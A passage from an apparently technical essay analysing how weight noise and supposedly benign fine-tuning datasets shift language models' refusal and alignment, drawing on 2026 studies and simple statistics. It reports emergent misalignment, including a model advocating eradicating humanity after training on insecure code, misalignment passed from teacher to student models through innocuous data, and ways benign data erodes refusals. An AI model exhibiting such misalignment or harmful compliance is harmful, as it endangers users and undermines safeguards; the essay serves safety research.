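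Averages over random directions can hide large differences between particular ones. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an alignment direction with harmful directions. The alignment direction was a model's weights after alignment training minus its weights before. The harmful directions were the weight changes from fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 10 to 500 harmful examples. The model stayed safe over a long stretch of the alignment direction, but a short move along a harmful direction sharply raised its harmfulness rate, a pattern they called a narrow safety basin.

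Yang and colleagues' own measurements cast doubt on their conclusion that movement at right angles to the alignment direction is what endangers safety. The cosine between two directions is 0 at a right angle and 1 when they coincide. The alignment direction's cosine averaged 0.0006 with harmful directions and 0.0085 with random ones. Random directions are therefore also nearly at right angles to it, yet Peng and colleagues could move the weights some way along them without losing refusals. Harmful fine-tuning must find directions that are dangerous for some further reason.

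Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a set of directions that affects only safety and found none in five Llama and Qwen models. They fine-tuned models on mathematics or on harmful examples, then kept only the part of each update along the strongest directions of alignment training. For comparison, they kept an equally large part along random directions. The strongest alignment directions made mathematical updates more useful and harmful updates more harmful, so the model's behaviour seems to be generally sensitive to changes along them.

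The difference between keeping alignment directions and keeping random ones was modest. In the smallest Llama model, harmful fine-tuning raised a harmfulness score from 2.80 to 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping three quarters of the alignment directions gave 3.66, and keeping the same number of random ones gave about 3.55. In a small Qwen model, one of the two random comparisons did slightly more harm than the alignment directions.

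Isotropic noise barely moves the weights in any particular direction, dangerous or not. With seven billion weights and σ = 0.001, the noise vector has a length of about 84, because the tiny changes add up over so many weights, but its component along any one direction chosen in advance is typically only about 0.001. A fine-tune of length 1 that pointed along a dangerous direction would move the weights about a thousand times further in that direction, despite being far shorter overall.

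### Noise that raised harmfulness

More recent tests found no comparable flat region. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to all the weights of two models and tested them on requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful behaviours. They scored the responses with a classifier built for HarmBench, with Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3, and by checking for refusal phrases at the start. The table gives the harmfulness rates and the perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

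| Model | Noise level | Perplexity | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | none | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| | 1 | 10.4 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| | 2 | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | none | 7.6 | 29.7% | 30.7% | 33.3% |
| | 1 | 10.0 | 31.4% | 32.7% | 33.1% |
| | 2 | 22.1 | 24.9% | 39.0% | 39.9% |

The noise levels cannot be standard deviations in the weights' own units, because a typical language model weight is on the order of 0.02 and noise of size 1 would be far larger. Perplexity is a better guide to the noise's scale. The lower level raised Llama's perplexity by about a quarter and its harmfulness rate by about three or four points. The higher level more than doubled its perplexity and raised its harmfulness rate by 6 to 15 points.

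These results are compatible with a safety basin. For very small noise, theory predicts nearly even odds of harm and improvement, with effects too small for most benchmarks to detect. With medium noise, the damage grows to a few percentage points. Peng and colleagues used a list of 80 requests, where one changed response shifts the score by 1.25 points, so a rise of three points could look like no change. Large noise causes the collapse they saw at the edge of the basin. The two studies also used different prompts. Llama-3 already answered about a tenth of the HarmBench requests harmfully, so Liu and colleagues were probably testing more requests on which the model was close to the boundary between refusing and complying.

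For Qwen2, the sign of the effect depends on the judge. At the higher noise level, alignment improved by almost five points according to the HarmBench classifier but worsened by seven or eight on the other two measures. Less coherent text may no longer count as real help with a crime, even though the model has stopped refusing. In an extreme case, Liu and colleagues quantized Qwen2's weights and internal signals to four bits each, which raised perplexity above 3,000 and plainly broke the model. The harmfulness rate was then 0% by the HarmBench classifier, 72% by Llama Guard and 100% by the refusal check. The measured alignment effect is about +30 or −67 points, depending on the judge.

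After 100 steps of further safety training, Llama-3 had a rate of 10.7% under the stronger noise, as judged by Llama Guard, compared with 22.3% for the original model under the same noise.

Liu and colleagues define a model's fragility as the expected rise in its loss (the quantity that training reduces) when Gaussian noise is added to its weights. To second order, this is the mean effect derived above, with the sign reversed and the loss in place of the score. Their tables also give a single rate for each noise level, not the number of noisy copies that got worse, so the harmful share has to come from experiments on other abilities.

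### Neural Thickets

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, asked how often weight noise makes a model better at a task. For a task score s, they define the solution density as

δ(m) = Pr[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m], for ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

δ(m) is the probability that a noisy copy scores at least m higher than the original. With m = 0 it includes ties, so the harmful share for that task is 1 − δ(0). They used σ = 0.001, about a twentieth of a typical weight and well below the noise at which Peng and colleagues saw refusals collapse.

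Density, the share of noisy copies that match or beat the original, grew with model size. Gan and Isola used the same σ and procedure to make 500 noisy copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, none of the smallest model's copies matched the original, but 64% of the largest model's copies matched or beat it. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

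The second-order formula gives a rough idea of what changed. If none of 500 copies matches the original, the quantity inside Φ is probably at least 2.5, so noise of 0.001 is not small for that model, and the model sits near a peak. A harmful share of 36% puts the quantity at −0.36, which means positive curvature. Gan and Isola describe their own maps similarly, with small models on local peaks of accuracy and large ones in valleys with higher ground nearby.

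The copies that improved were mostly specialists, and the noise that helped most with one task tended to hurt others. Gan and Isola tested 500 copies on seven tasks, four in mathematics and one each in programming, story writing and chemistry, and computed one minus the average correlation between tasks. This measure is near 0 if the same copies do well at everything and near 1 if success at one task is unrelated to success at another. The measure increased with model size.

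A small experiment by Gan and Isola suggests where such neighbourhoods come from. They trained a simple network to continue curves. When they trained it on many kinds of curve, noisy copies of the network produced varied continuations, and some fitted a given straight line better than the original did. When they trained it only on straight lines, it was already nearly perfect at them, and noise couldn't improve it. Similarly, adding noise to a chat model that has had heavy refusal training may not improve its score on a refusal benchmark, but may still produce some copies that are better at mathematics.

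None of the seven tasks measures alignment, and success on one task poorly predicts success on another, so the 64% cannot be taken as the share of copies with better alignment. The same design could be used to measure that share by drawing 500 copies at a stated σ, testing them on a safety benchmark that the starting model fails fairly often, and counting the copies that do better, worse and equally well. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report those counts.

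Gan and Isola also built a training method, RandOpt, out of noisy copies. It draws up to 5,000 copies, keeps the 50 that score best on 200 practice questions, and answers each new question by a vote among them. It mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods with the same amount of compute. On GSM8K with a three-billion-weight model, 19 percentage points of the gain were superficial, coming from putting answers in the format the checker accepted, and about 12 came from solving problems that the original model had got wrong.

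In October 2026, Dufour and colleagues showed that the gains do not require nearby experts in weight space. They left the weights alone and changed only the logits, the scores a model assigns to every possible next token. Each "copy" had its own fixed random noise added to these scores, which made some tokens slightly more likely throughout. Selection and voting worked as before. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 63.3% on its own, 74.7% with weight noise and 81.3% with logit noise. Voting over ordinary random samples from the unmodified model reached 77.7%. Under the original study's settings, weight noise and logit noise were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

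Their explanation is that the copies make different mistakes and voting cancels many of them. Selecting copies on the practice questions also helps, mainly in weaker models whose typical answers are wrong. On 200 new Countdown puzzles, the selected copies averaged 69.7%, only slightly above randomly chosen copies (69.4%) and the original (67.7%). The best single copy beat the original by 11 points on the practice puzzles but by only 2.4 points on new ones.

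This criticism is aimed at RandOpt and doesn't affect the solution densities, which involve no voting. But Dufour and colleagues also give a reason to treat shares of this kind with care. All copies are compared with the same baseline score, so if the original happens to do badly on a short list of questions, almost any change can look like an improvement. In their tests on single components of OLMo, between 92% and 98% of the disturbed copies beat the original on the practice puzzles for several kinds of component. On new puzzles, however, adding random noise to all the weights raised the score by only 1.7 points on average, or about three puzzles in 200.

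### The same network written differently

A harmful share for isotropic noise also depends on something that has no effect on the model's behaviour. Suppose part of a network multiplies two weights, both equal to 1. Replacing them with 10 and 0.1 leaves the product at 1, so the network computes exactly the same function. Now add independent noise with standard deviation 0.01 to each weight. If the weights are a and b, the product changes by approximately

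b·ε₁ + a·ε₂

which has standard deviation 0.01·√(a² + b²). This is 0.014 for the pair (1, 1) and 0.100 for the pair (10, 0.1), about seven times as much.

The harmful share can change as well. Let the alignment score be highest when the product is 1.02 and fall off equally on both sides. Noise then improves the score only if the new product lies between 1 and 1.04. For the pair (1, 1), almost every increase stays within that range, and the harmful share is 50%. For (10, 0.1), many increases overshoot, and the share is 84%. (The second-order formula gives 64% and 99% here. With only two weights, the curved term doesn't stay close to its mean.)

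Real networks allow many such rewritings. In a low-rank adapter, multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 leaves the update BA unchanged. In a network that uses the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. Training produces one of these equivalent versions for reasons unrelated to alignment, but adding the same amount of noise to every weight affects each version differently.

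Peng and colleagues scaled their noise to each layer to remove this kind of dependence. If the weights 10 and 0.1 are in separate layers, their method adds noise of 0.1 to the first and 0.001 to the second. The product then varies by 0.014, the same as for (1, 1), so layer scaling removes the dependence in this example.

Scaling the noise to each layer does not solve the problem when a rewriting changes only some of the layer's weights. For example, two separate products might have weights (1, 1) in one layer and (1, 1) in the next. Rewriting only the first product as 10 × 0.1 changes the layers to (10, 1) and (0.1, 1). The weight of 10 increases the noise for its entire layer, and the layer-scaled noise disturbs both products about five times as much as before, including the one whose weights have not changed. Making the noise proportional to each weight would solve this case, but a weight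 of zero could then never change. It would also fail for rewritings that mix weights together, such as BA = (BM)(M⁻¹A), where M can be any invertible matrix.

Layer scaling therefore makes comparisons between models fairer, but it does not make the noise neutral. It also changes the distribution of perturbed models, because layers with large weights receive large disturbances. That may be sensible, but it needs to be justified separately.

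### How closely noise resembles fine-tuning

Even a perfect repair would leave noise different from the changes that people actually make. In a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, noise with σ = 0.001 has a total length (Frobenius norm) of about 4.1. This length is spread over all 4,096 directions in which the matrix can act, so the noise changes the response to any input of length 1 by at most about 0.13. A rank-16 adapter with the same total length, spread evenly over its 16 directions, changes the response to inputs of length 1 in those directions by about 1.0, eight times the maximum for the noise. Isotropic noise also averages to zero, so it lacks the average shift that training data produce in the weights.

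Peng and colleagues ran into this difference when they tried to plot the path of a fine-tune on their maps. The path occupies very few dimensions, and a random direction is almost perpendicular to all of them, so the path hardly shows up in a random slice of the basin. They instead had to use the line from the starting model to the finished fine-tune. Ten harmful training examples were enough to take LLaMA2 out of the basin and raise its harmfulness rate on the 520 requests to 85%. Mixing 100 safe examples with 100 harmful ones kept the model in the basin. These fine-tunes were not benign, but they show how much the choice of direction matters.

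VISAGE scores would help predict the effects of fine-tuning if a model's tolerance to noise predicted its tolerance to fine-tuning. LLaMA2 had a higher VISAGE score than Vicuna (85 against 73) and a lower harmfulness rate after training on ten harmful examples (85% against 89%). This is weak evidence, because with only two models the rankings would agree by chance half the time.

Gaussian noise is a closer match for rounding errors from quantization, which also disturb every weight a little and serve no behavioural aim, but it is still a rough stand-in. Liu and colleagues report that storing Llama-3's weights at four bits raised its perplexity only to 9.0, less than the weaker noise did, but increased its harmfulness rate on the HarmBench classifier from 10.7% to 21.0%. The same rounding lowered Qwen2's rate by two percentage points.

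## Randomly drawn datasets and the meaning of benign

Most people who modify a language model train it on examples, so a random fine-tune usually means a fine-tune on a random dataset. Unlike Gaussian noise, datasets have no standard distribution, so a researcher has to choose a sampling frame, the list from which the sample is drawn, and then decide which entries count as benign.

### Ways to draw a dataset

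The most literal method is to draw every token independently and uniformly from the model's vocabulary. With 128,000 tokens, roughly the size of Llama 3's vocabulary, there are about 10⁵¹¹ possible texts of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. The chance that a text opens with any given five-token phrase is about 3 in 10²⁶. A model trained on such data learns to produce gibberish, so its safety score depends mostly on how the judge scores gibberish. The distribution also differs between models, because a sentence's probability depends on how each model splits it into tokens. The researcher also has to choose a distribution of lengths, since no uniform distribution exists over texts of every length. Drawing the text from a language model would make it readable, but the data would reflect that model's tendencies, as happens when a model trains on its own answers.

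Drawing from a public catalogue, such as the datasets on Hugging Face, at least yields data that somebody thought worth uploading. It favours whatever people upload most, which includes copies and slight variations of popular sets, benchmark questions, machine-written text and English. It leaves out most of the data that hospitals and companies train on, because they keep it private. If every entry is equally likely to be drawn, a corpus uploaded as 200 separate entries is 200 times as likely to be sampled as a corpus uploaded as one. Weighting by downloads would remove that problem but favour famous datasets, many of which people download but never train on.

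Researchers mostly avoid these difficulties by using a few familiar datasets. Alpaca contains 52,000 instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. Dolly has 15,000, written by employees of the software company Databricks, and GSM8K contains several thousand school mathematics problems. All three consist mainly of short English requests with direct answers, and none is newer than 2023. Three research teams whose 2026 results appear below all used Alpaca and Dolly as their benign data, so their agreement is stronger evidence about those two datasets than about benign data in general.

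Datasets could also be drawn from published studies of misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compiled 49 dataset files from research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. Earlier studies had reported that 41 of the files induce it. Of the other eight, two are controls and six come from related research on odd generalizations. A file drawn at random from this list would therefore have an 84% chance of being one reported to induce emergent misalignment. But a dataset usually enters this literature because it had an effect, since researchers who notice nothing unusual after training have little to publish.

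The 84% figure also depends on what counts as a dataset. Two earlier papers supply 30 of the 49 files, in pairs that differ in how blatant the bad answers are. Each of these 30 files also contains an aligned answer to every prompt. If each file's aligned answers counted as a separate dataset, there would be 79 datasets, and 52% of them would induce misalignment. Domingues and colleagues needed datasets that cause the effect to build a test for it, so the imbalance suited their purpose, but the list cannot be used to estimate how often fine-tuning does harm.

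Random subsets of one corpus are the easiest to define exactly. A researcher can state the corpus, the number of examples and the random seed, and anyone can repeat the draw. But the subsets resemble each other. Two random sets of 1,000 Alpaca examples have nearly the same mix of topics and answer styles, so fine-tuning on 500 such sets would give a very precise estimate of Alpaca's effect but little information about the effect of another corpus, such as Dolly.

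### Why the effects of training examples add up

With weight noise, every draw had an equally likely opposite, so small effects cancelled and the harmful share was close to one half. Training data have no such symmetry. Each example moves the weights by a small step u that makes its answer more probable, and no matching example exists that would make the same answer less probable. If curvature is negligible, n examples change the alignment score by about

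ΔA ≈ g·(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

where g is again the gradient of the score. The number g·u is the push that one example gives to alignment. Write m for the average push in the corpus and s for its standard deviation. The total for n randomly drawn examples has mean nm and standard deviation s√n, so

Pr(ΔA < 0) ≈ Φ(−m√n / s)

If m is exactly zero, the harmful share is one half for any number of examples n, but if m is even slightly negative, the share rises with n. The table assumes an average push of −0.1s.

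| Examples drawn | Harmful share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

An average push of a tenth of a standard deviation is hardly noticeable in a single example, but it determines the sign of the combined push for almost every set of 1,000. If the average push were +0.1 standard deviations, the harmful share would fall from 46% of single examples to 0.1% of sets of 1,000. The derivation assumes that every training step starts from the original weights, which becomes less accurate as training continues.

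The formula also shows why many subsets of one corpus cannot replace many corpora. Each corpus has its own m, and large subsets mostly reproduce the sign of that m. The harmful share across all corpora is therefore roughly the fraction of corpora with a negative m. Thirty tests, using ten subsets from each of three corpora, give only about three independent observations of that fraction.

Ordinary instruction data give a reason to expect a negative m, because nearly every example shows a request followed by an answer rather than a refusal. Each training step makes answering a little more likely, and some of this increase carries over to requests the model used to refuse.

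Measurements inside models support this account. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) compared Llama-3's internal activity on harmful requests before and after benign fine-tuning. Activity associated with complying increased considerably. Harmful and harmless prompts still produced clearly different activity, so the model could apparently still tell them apart. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) found something similar in a Llama-3.1 model trained on 100 Alpaca examples. Signals for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but signals for compliance grew earlier and ended up higher. Starting the model's response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered its harmfulness rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing the weights. In another version of the model, the same phrase lowered the rate only from 85.7% to 34.9%.

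There is also evidence that benign fine-tunes move the weights in a common direction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained three models on 5,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly and tracked how the weights moved. They compared this movement with the direction produced by training on harmful answers and the direction produced by safety training. In all six combinations of model and corpus, the weights moved steadily along the harmful direction and hardly at all along the safety direction, while the models' safety scores fell. A random weight change of the same size would have had almost no component along either direction.

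Training on harmful answers and training on Dolly both teach a model to respond to requests, so the overlap may have more to do with answering than with harmfulness. That would fit the explanation above. Wang and colleagues also obtained the safety direction with a different training method, which may partly explain why fine-tuning hardly moved along it.

The loss of safety was not proportional to how far the weights moved. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the weights moved quickly at first, but the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the weights moved more slowly, but the score dropped below 1. This resembles the edge of the safety basin that Peng and colleagues mapped by adding noise to the weights, and it means a linear formula can at best predict the direction of the effect.

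### What subsets of Alpaca and Dolly did

*Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) made the danger of harmless-looking data widely known. In *What is in your safe data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson asked which examples in such data are responsible. Their work and later studies led to the view that a few unusual examples cause most of the damage, because their training steps conflict with those of safety training.

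Guo and colleagues tested this view on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained all of its weights on 100 Alpaca examples, either drawn at random or rated by one of two existing methods as conflicting least with safety. They repeated the experiment on two versions of the model with extra refusal training. The table gives harmfulness rates on HEx-PHI, a list of harmful requests that Qi and colleagues introduced.

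| Starting model | Before | Random examples | Low-conflict, method 1 | Low-conflict, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Every set raised the rate above 50%. The low-conflict sets did less damage than the random ones in five of the six comparisons and more in the sixth. A few bad examples therefore cannot explain the whole effect, and most of the corpus seems to raise the rate. Dolly gave similar results to Alpaca. In Guo and colleagues' main experiments, which of the two did more damage depended on the starting model. Alpaca did more damage to Llama-3.1 (75.4% against 66.9%), and Dolly did more to Qwen2.5 (73.6% against 63.6%).

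These figures come from a harsh test. The two models with extra safety training started at 0%, so they had no room to improve. Training on 100 examples cut the unmodified Llama model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 69% to 55%, which suggests the recipe did more damage than most users would accept. Fine-tuning the unmodified model on 100 Alpaca examples using a low-rank adapter, with its own settings, lowered the harmfulness rate to 2.4%.

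Zhang and colleagues used low-rank adapters throughout. They drew 1,000 examples at random from Alpaca or Dolly, did this three times and reported the average. Three models, two corpora and three benchmarks give 18 comparisons with the untouched models. The harmfulness rate rose in 14 of them and fell in four. All four decreases were on HEx-PHI, where the reported figures for Alpaca and Dolly are identical for each model, so the table may contain one set of results twice. Counting that set once leaves 13 increases and two decreases.

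These counts are the closest the three studies come to reporting what share of random subsets do harm, but they don't show how often a single subset does, because each entry is an average of three. The same fine-tunes also appear under all three benchmarks, and a model that gets worse on one list of harmful requests will probably get worse on another.

The number of examples can determine whether fine-tuning raises or lowers harmfulness. Fine-tuning on 1,000 random Alpaca examples lowered Llama-3.1's harmfulness rate on HEx-PHI from 7.9% to 5.2%, but fine-tuning on 10,000 raised it to 34.5%. In the linear approximation, adding examples from the same corpus increases the size of the average effect but never changes its sign. A study that defines its ensemble as "random subsets of Alpaca" must therefore state their size.

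Subsets that are not random can differ far more. Wang and colleagues grouped examples by an estimate of how much each would weaken safety, and trained models on sets of 1,000 with different average risk. Qwen3-8B's harmfulness rate ranged from 2.6% to 71.3% across five such sets from Dolly, and Llama-3.1's ranged from 0.4% to 65.8% across sets from Alpaca. Researchers routinely call both corpora benign. Sampling uniformly from subsets of Dolly would almost never produce one of the extreme sets, because random draws mix high-risk and low-risk examples. A distribution of the datasets users actually upload might well produce them, because a company that needs one kind of answer will choose examples of that kind.

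### Benign by content

The usual test for benign data is based on their content. Guo and colleagues, for instance, require "no harmful content and no refusal demonstrations". Anyone with the file can apply this test, but content that looks harmless to a reader may still change a model for the worse. The compilation by Domingues and colleagues includes a set of 200 harmless but scatological answers and another of about 5,000 statements of unpopular taste in art and music. Earlier studies reported that both sets induce misalignment, although no single example would look dangerous to a reader.

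Some data pass any inspection of their meaning but can still make a model misaligned. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found that student models inherited misalignment from a misaligned teacher model that began with the same weights, even though the prompts were benign. The paper also describes earlier work in which models picked up a misaligned teacher's behaviour from number sequences it had written. A content test would have to cover who wrote the data as well as what they mean.

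The ensemble also depends on how strict the test is. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built ten datasets that an automated safety monitor does not flag, although every answer has a definite flaw, such as an overconfident financial forecast. One dataset consists of refusals to answer ordinary history questions. A filter for dangerous content would keep all ten, while a careful reader who also checked for accuracy and helpfulness would probably reject them. Either test could be described as a check for harmful content, but the two would produce different ensembles.

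Fine-tuning data can also improve a model's behaviour. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on thirteen inducing datasets and on a benign control for each. Twelve of the thirteen controls used the same prompts as the inducing dataset, with aligned answers in place of the bad ones. They then measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Their score is the change in the rate of misbehaviour divided by the largest possible increase, so 0 means no change, 1 means the worst possible result, and a negative number means an improvement (the alignment effect uses the opposite sign).

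The inducing runs averaged 0.233 and the 104 benign runs averaged −0.023, so the benign data made the models slightly better. Nearly all of this improvement came from deception, which scored −0.114, while the other seven behaviours averaged about −0.002. The standard deviation across the benign runs was 0.063. If the results were normally distributed, about 36% of the benign runs would have made the model worse, but Domingues and colleagues don't report the actual share.

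That is far from the harmfulness rates of 50% to 80% seen after training on Alpaca. Domingues and colleagues trained more lightly, with low-rank adapters and a single pass through the data, and most of their score measures things other than refusal. The data probably also contributed to the difference. An aligned answer to a misleading or dangerous prompt may be a correction or a refusal, and Guo and colleagues' definition of benign data excludes refusals. They use "benign" for data that contains nothing bad, while Domingues and colleagues use it for data that shows the model behaving well.

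Even with well-behaved data, the effect of fine-tuning depends on how the model behaved beforehand. Askin and colleagues took models they had made misaligned and trained them on aligned answers from three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks, such as giving advice and summarizing. Most of the resulting models showed almost no misalignment, whichever subject or task had caused it. The same answers could do little to improve a model that already behaved well.

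### Benign by intent

A fine-tune can also count as benign because the person who made it meant no harm. This sense is closest to the concern about accidental damage, and the title of Qi and colleagues' paper uses it. Classifying fine-tunes by intent can give the opposite result from classifying them by content. A security team may train a model on harmful answers to help build a better filter, and an attacker may upload innocent-looking examples knowing that they weaken refusals.

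If "benign" describes a person's intent, the same dataset can be benign or malicious depending on who uses it. The ensemble must then be a distribution over people and their purposes as well as over datasets. Public files seldom record a purpose, and people with malicious purposes have a reason to lie about them. In laboratory studies, the intent is hypothetical. The researchers who trained a Llama model on 100 Alpaca examples did not need the model itself. They chose data with harmless content and assumed that a well-meaning user might have chosen something similar.

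But well-meaning users, such as the company tired of needless refusals, may choose quite different data. Excluding such users because their data are risky would mean defining "benign" by outcome instead of intent.

### Benign by outcome

Excluding every fine-tune that lowers the alignment score makes the share of harmful fine-tunes among those that remain zero by definition. A looser rule that counts a fine-tune as benign if the score falls by at most some tolerance τ is also circular, because it excludes all larger drops.

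The share of the remaining fine-tunes that lower the score also depends on the tolerance τ. If 60% of all fine-tunes lower the score, and 20% lower it by more than τ, removing that 20% leaves 80 of every 100 fine-tunes. Of those 80, 40 still lower the score, a share of 50%. With a smaller tolerance that removes 40%, the share is 20 out of 60, or 33%. At τ = 0, the share is zero. Someone who chooses the tolerance after seeing the results can therefore report any figure between zero and the original 60%.

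A milder form of the outcome test appears in the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built. It covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as sycophancy and deception. A forecaster must predict whether training a certain model on a certain dataset will increase a certain failure. Since any training may shift a model a little, Chen and colleagues first measured the ordinary drift. They trained models on six sets of 1,000 factual questions and answers, in astronomy, geography, law, music theory, education and health. An increase counts as misalignment only if it is statistically significant and larger than

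τ = μ̂ + Kσ̂

Here μ̂ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the change after the six benign fine-tunes. K is the smallest multiplier for which, on average, at most 5% of held-out benign results count as misalignment.

This makes sense for a benchmark meant to detect unusually harmful datasets, but it cannot show whether benign fine-tuning does harm, because the procedure limits the answer to about 5% in advance. If all six question sets made a model somewhat more deceptive, μ̂ would rise and the increase would count as normal. The choice of benign sets also affects the labels of other datasets. When Chen and colleagues removed the health questions from the calibration, 8 of the 426 labels in their test set changed, all from "no misalignment" to "misalignment".

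The benchmark also tests only for significant increases in a failure, so a dataset that makes a model more honest gets the same label as one that does nothing. In separate experiments on filtering training data, Chen and colleagues replaced every decrease with zero before averaging the changes in 15 failures. An average computed this way is positive even when harm and improvement are equally common. If the changes followed a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the average would be about +2 points. This matters little when comparing two filters, since both are scored the same way, but the figure can't be used as a mean alignment effect.

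### Insecure code written for teaching

One pair of datasets distinguishes all of these tests. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by training OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. Domingues and colleagues recount that the model then gave harmful responses to questions unrelated to programming and advocated eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues also made a version with the same code in the answers, but in which the user explicitly asks for insecure code for teaching purposes.

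A content test applied only to the answers must accept or reject both versions. A test applied to whole conversations can accept the teaching version, because a student who asks what a vulnerability looks like should get a vulnerable example. The intent test usually accepts it too, because an instructor who trains a model to write flawed exercises means no harm, although an attacker could add the same sentence about teaching to every request. As for outcome, Domingues and colleagues list the teaching version as one of the two controls, not as one of the 41 inducing files. They did not use it as the control in their own experiments, so its effect on the eight open models is unknown.

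If the two versions have different effects, the difference must come from the requests. One of the competing explanations for emergent misalignment is that a model learns from the intent or context its training data imply. Examples in which an assistant provides unsafe code without a warning imply a different kind of assistant from examples in which it provides such code for a lesson. If this explanation is right, an inspector cannot judge whether an answer is benign or harmful without seeing the request.

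The outcome test is no more reliable here, because even the original insecure code can pass it. Domingues and colleagues scored their fine-tunes with the eight open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues had used. After training on insecure code, the rate of misaligned answers averaged 0.00 across the eight open models. On Domingues and colleagues' own broader benchmark, discrimination increased by 0.18 for the same fine-tunes. A researcher who used only the eight questions would have classified insecure code as benign for these models.

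Secure code produced the worst result of any control. Ministral-3-14B scored 0.275 after training on it, which is above the average for the inducing datasets (0.233) and about half of Ministral's own average on them (0.565). No other control exceeded 0.090. Secure code is benign by content and by intent, so only an outcome test could exclude it. Domingues and colleagues kept it in their average and suggested that training on code in general might explain part of the shift. They trained each model only once per dataset, so the high score might also be an accident of one run.

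### How filtering moves the harmful share

Whichever test for benign data they use, researchers usually apply it by removing datasets from the sampling frame. Suppose the alignment effects of the datasets in a catalogue are symmetric around zero, so half of them do harm. Removing harmful data cuts off the bottom of this distribution, and removing data meant for safety training cuts off the top.

| Removed from the harmful end | Removed from the safe end | Harmful share of the rest |
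|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 0% | 20% | 62.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 5% | 20% | 60% |

Excluding some datasets doesn't change how the remaining ones affect the model. A researcher who excludes both harmful content and refusals, as Guo and colleagues do, trims both ends of the distribution of safety effects, so the result depends on which end was longer. Openly harmful answers are rare in general instruction data, whereas some developers add refusals on purpose. In corpora with added refusals, the rule may therefore remove mainly data that protect the model.

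A filter can also remove safety data by accident. A typical safety example pairs a dangerous request with a refusal, so a filter that searches the whole conversation for dangerous topics will delete it along with the conversations in which the assistant complied. The remaining corpus contains no dangerous requests, and the assistant in it always answers.

Removing a few refusals from a dataset could matter a good deal. Guo and colleagues found that after 100 benign examples had broken a model's refusals, training on ten safety examples brought its harmfulness rate back to 0%. After 5,000 benign examples, 50 safety examples were enough. If the effects of individual examples simply added up, each safety example would offset at least 10 benign ones in the first case and 100 in the second. The effects would then cancel out in a corpus with about 9% or 1% refusals, and filtering out those refusals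 would turn a neutral dataset into a harmful one. The estimate is crude because the safety examples came after the benign ones, and the last thing a model learns probably counts for more. But it fits Peng and colleagues' result for a mixture of safe and harmful examples.

Filtering by estimated risk removes examples only from the harmful end of the distribution. Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each corpus and removed the 20% they rated most likely to weaken safety. For Llama-3 trained on Alpaca, the filter reduced the harmfulness rate on DirectHarm4, another list of harmful requests, from 23.8% to 14.3%, compared with 12.8% before fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1, it reduced the rate from 61.8% to 32.5%, still far above the original 11%. Across three models, two corpora and three benchmarks, every filtered fine-tune was safer than its unfiltered counterpart but less safe than its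 starting model.

A much stricter selection reversed the effect on safety. When Zhang and colleagues trained on only the 1,000 examples with the lowest estimated risk, the fine-tuned model was safer than the starting model in 16 of the 18 comparisons, whereas random sets of the same size had made it less safe in 14. The two source corpora, the models and the training recipe were the same.

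## Random seeds, settings and training methods

A fine-tune depends on its dataset, its training recipe and random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. Changing the recipe can reverse a dataset's effect on safety. In Guo and colleagues' tests, 100 Alpaca examples made Llama-3.1 far more harmful when the researchers trained all its weights, but safer when they trained a low-rank adapter with other settings. An ensemble of fine-tunes therefore needs a probability for each recipe as well as for each dataset.

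### Splitting the variance

Suppose a researcher draws a dataset D, then a recipe R, then a seed S, trains the model and measures an alignment effect Y. The law of total variance splits the variance of Y into one part for each step:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | D]) + E[Var(E[Y | D, R] | D)] + E[Var(E[Y | D, R, S] | D, R)] + E[Var(Y | D, R, S)]

From left to right, the terms are the variance between datasets (V_D), between recipes for one dataset (V_R), between seeds for one dataset and recipe (V_S), and between repeated measurements of one model (V_M). If people choose recipes to suit their data, for instance more passes for small datasets, V_D includes part of the effect of the recipes.

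Now take n datasets, draw one recipe for each, and train k models per dataset with different seeds. The average measured effect has variance

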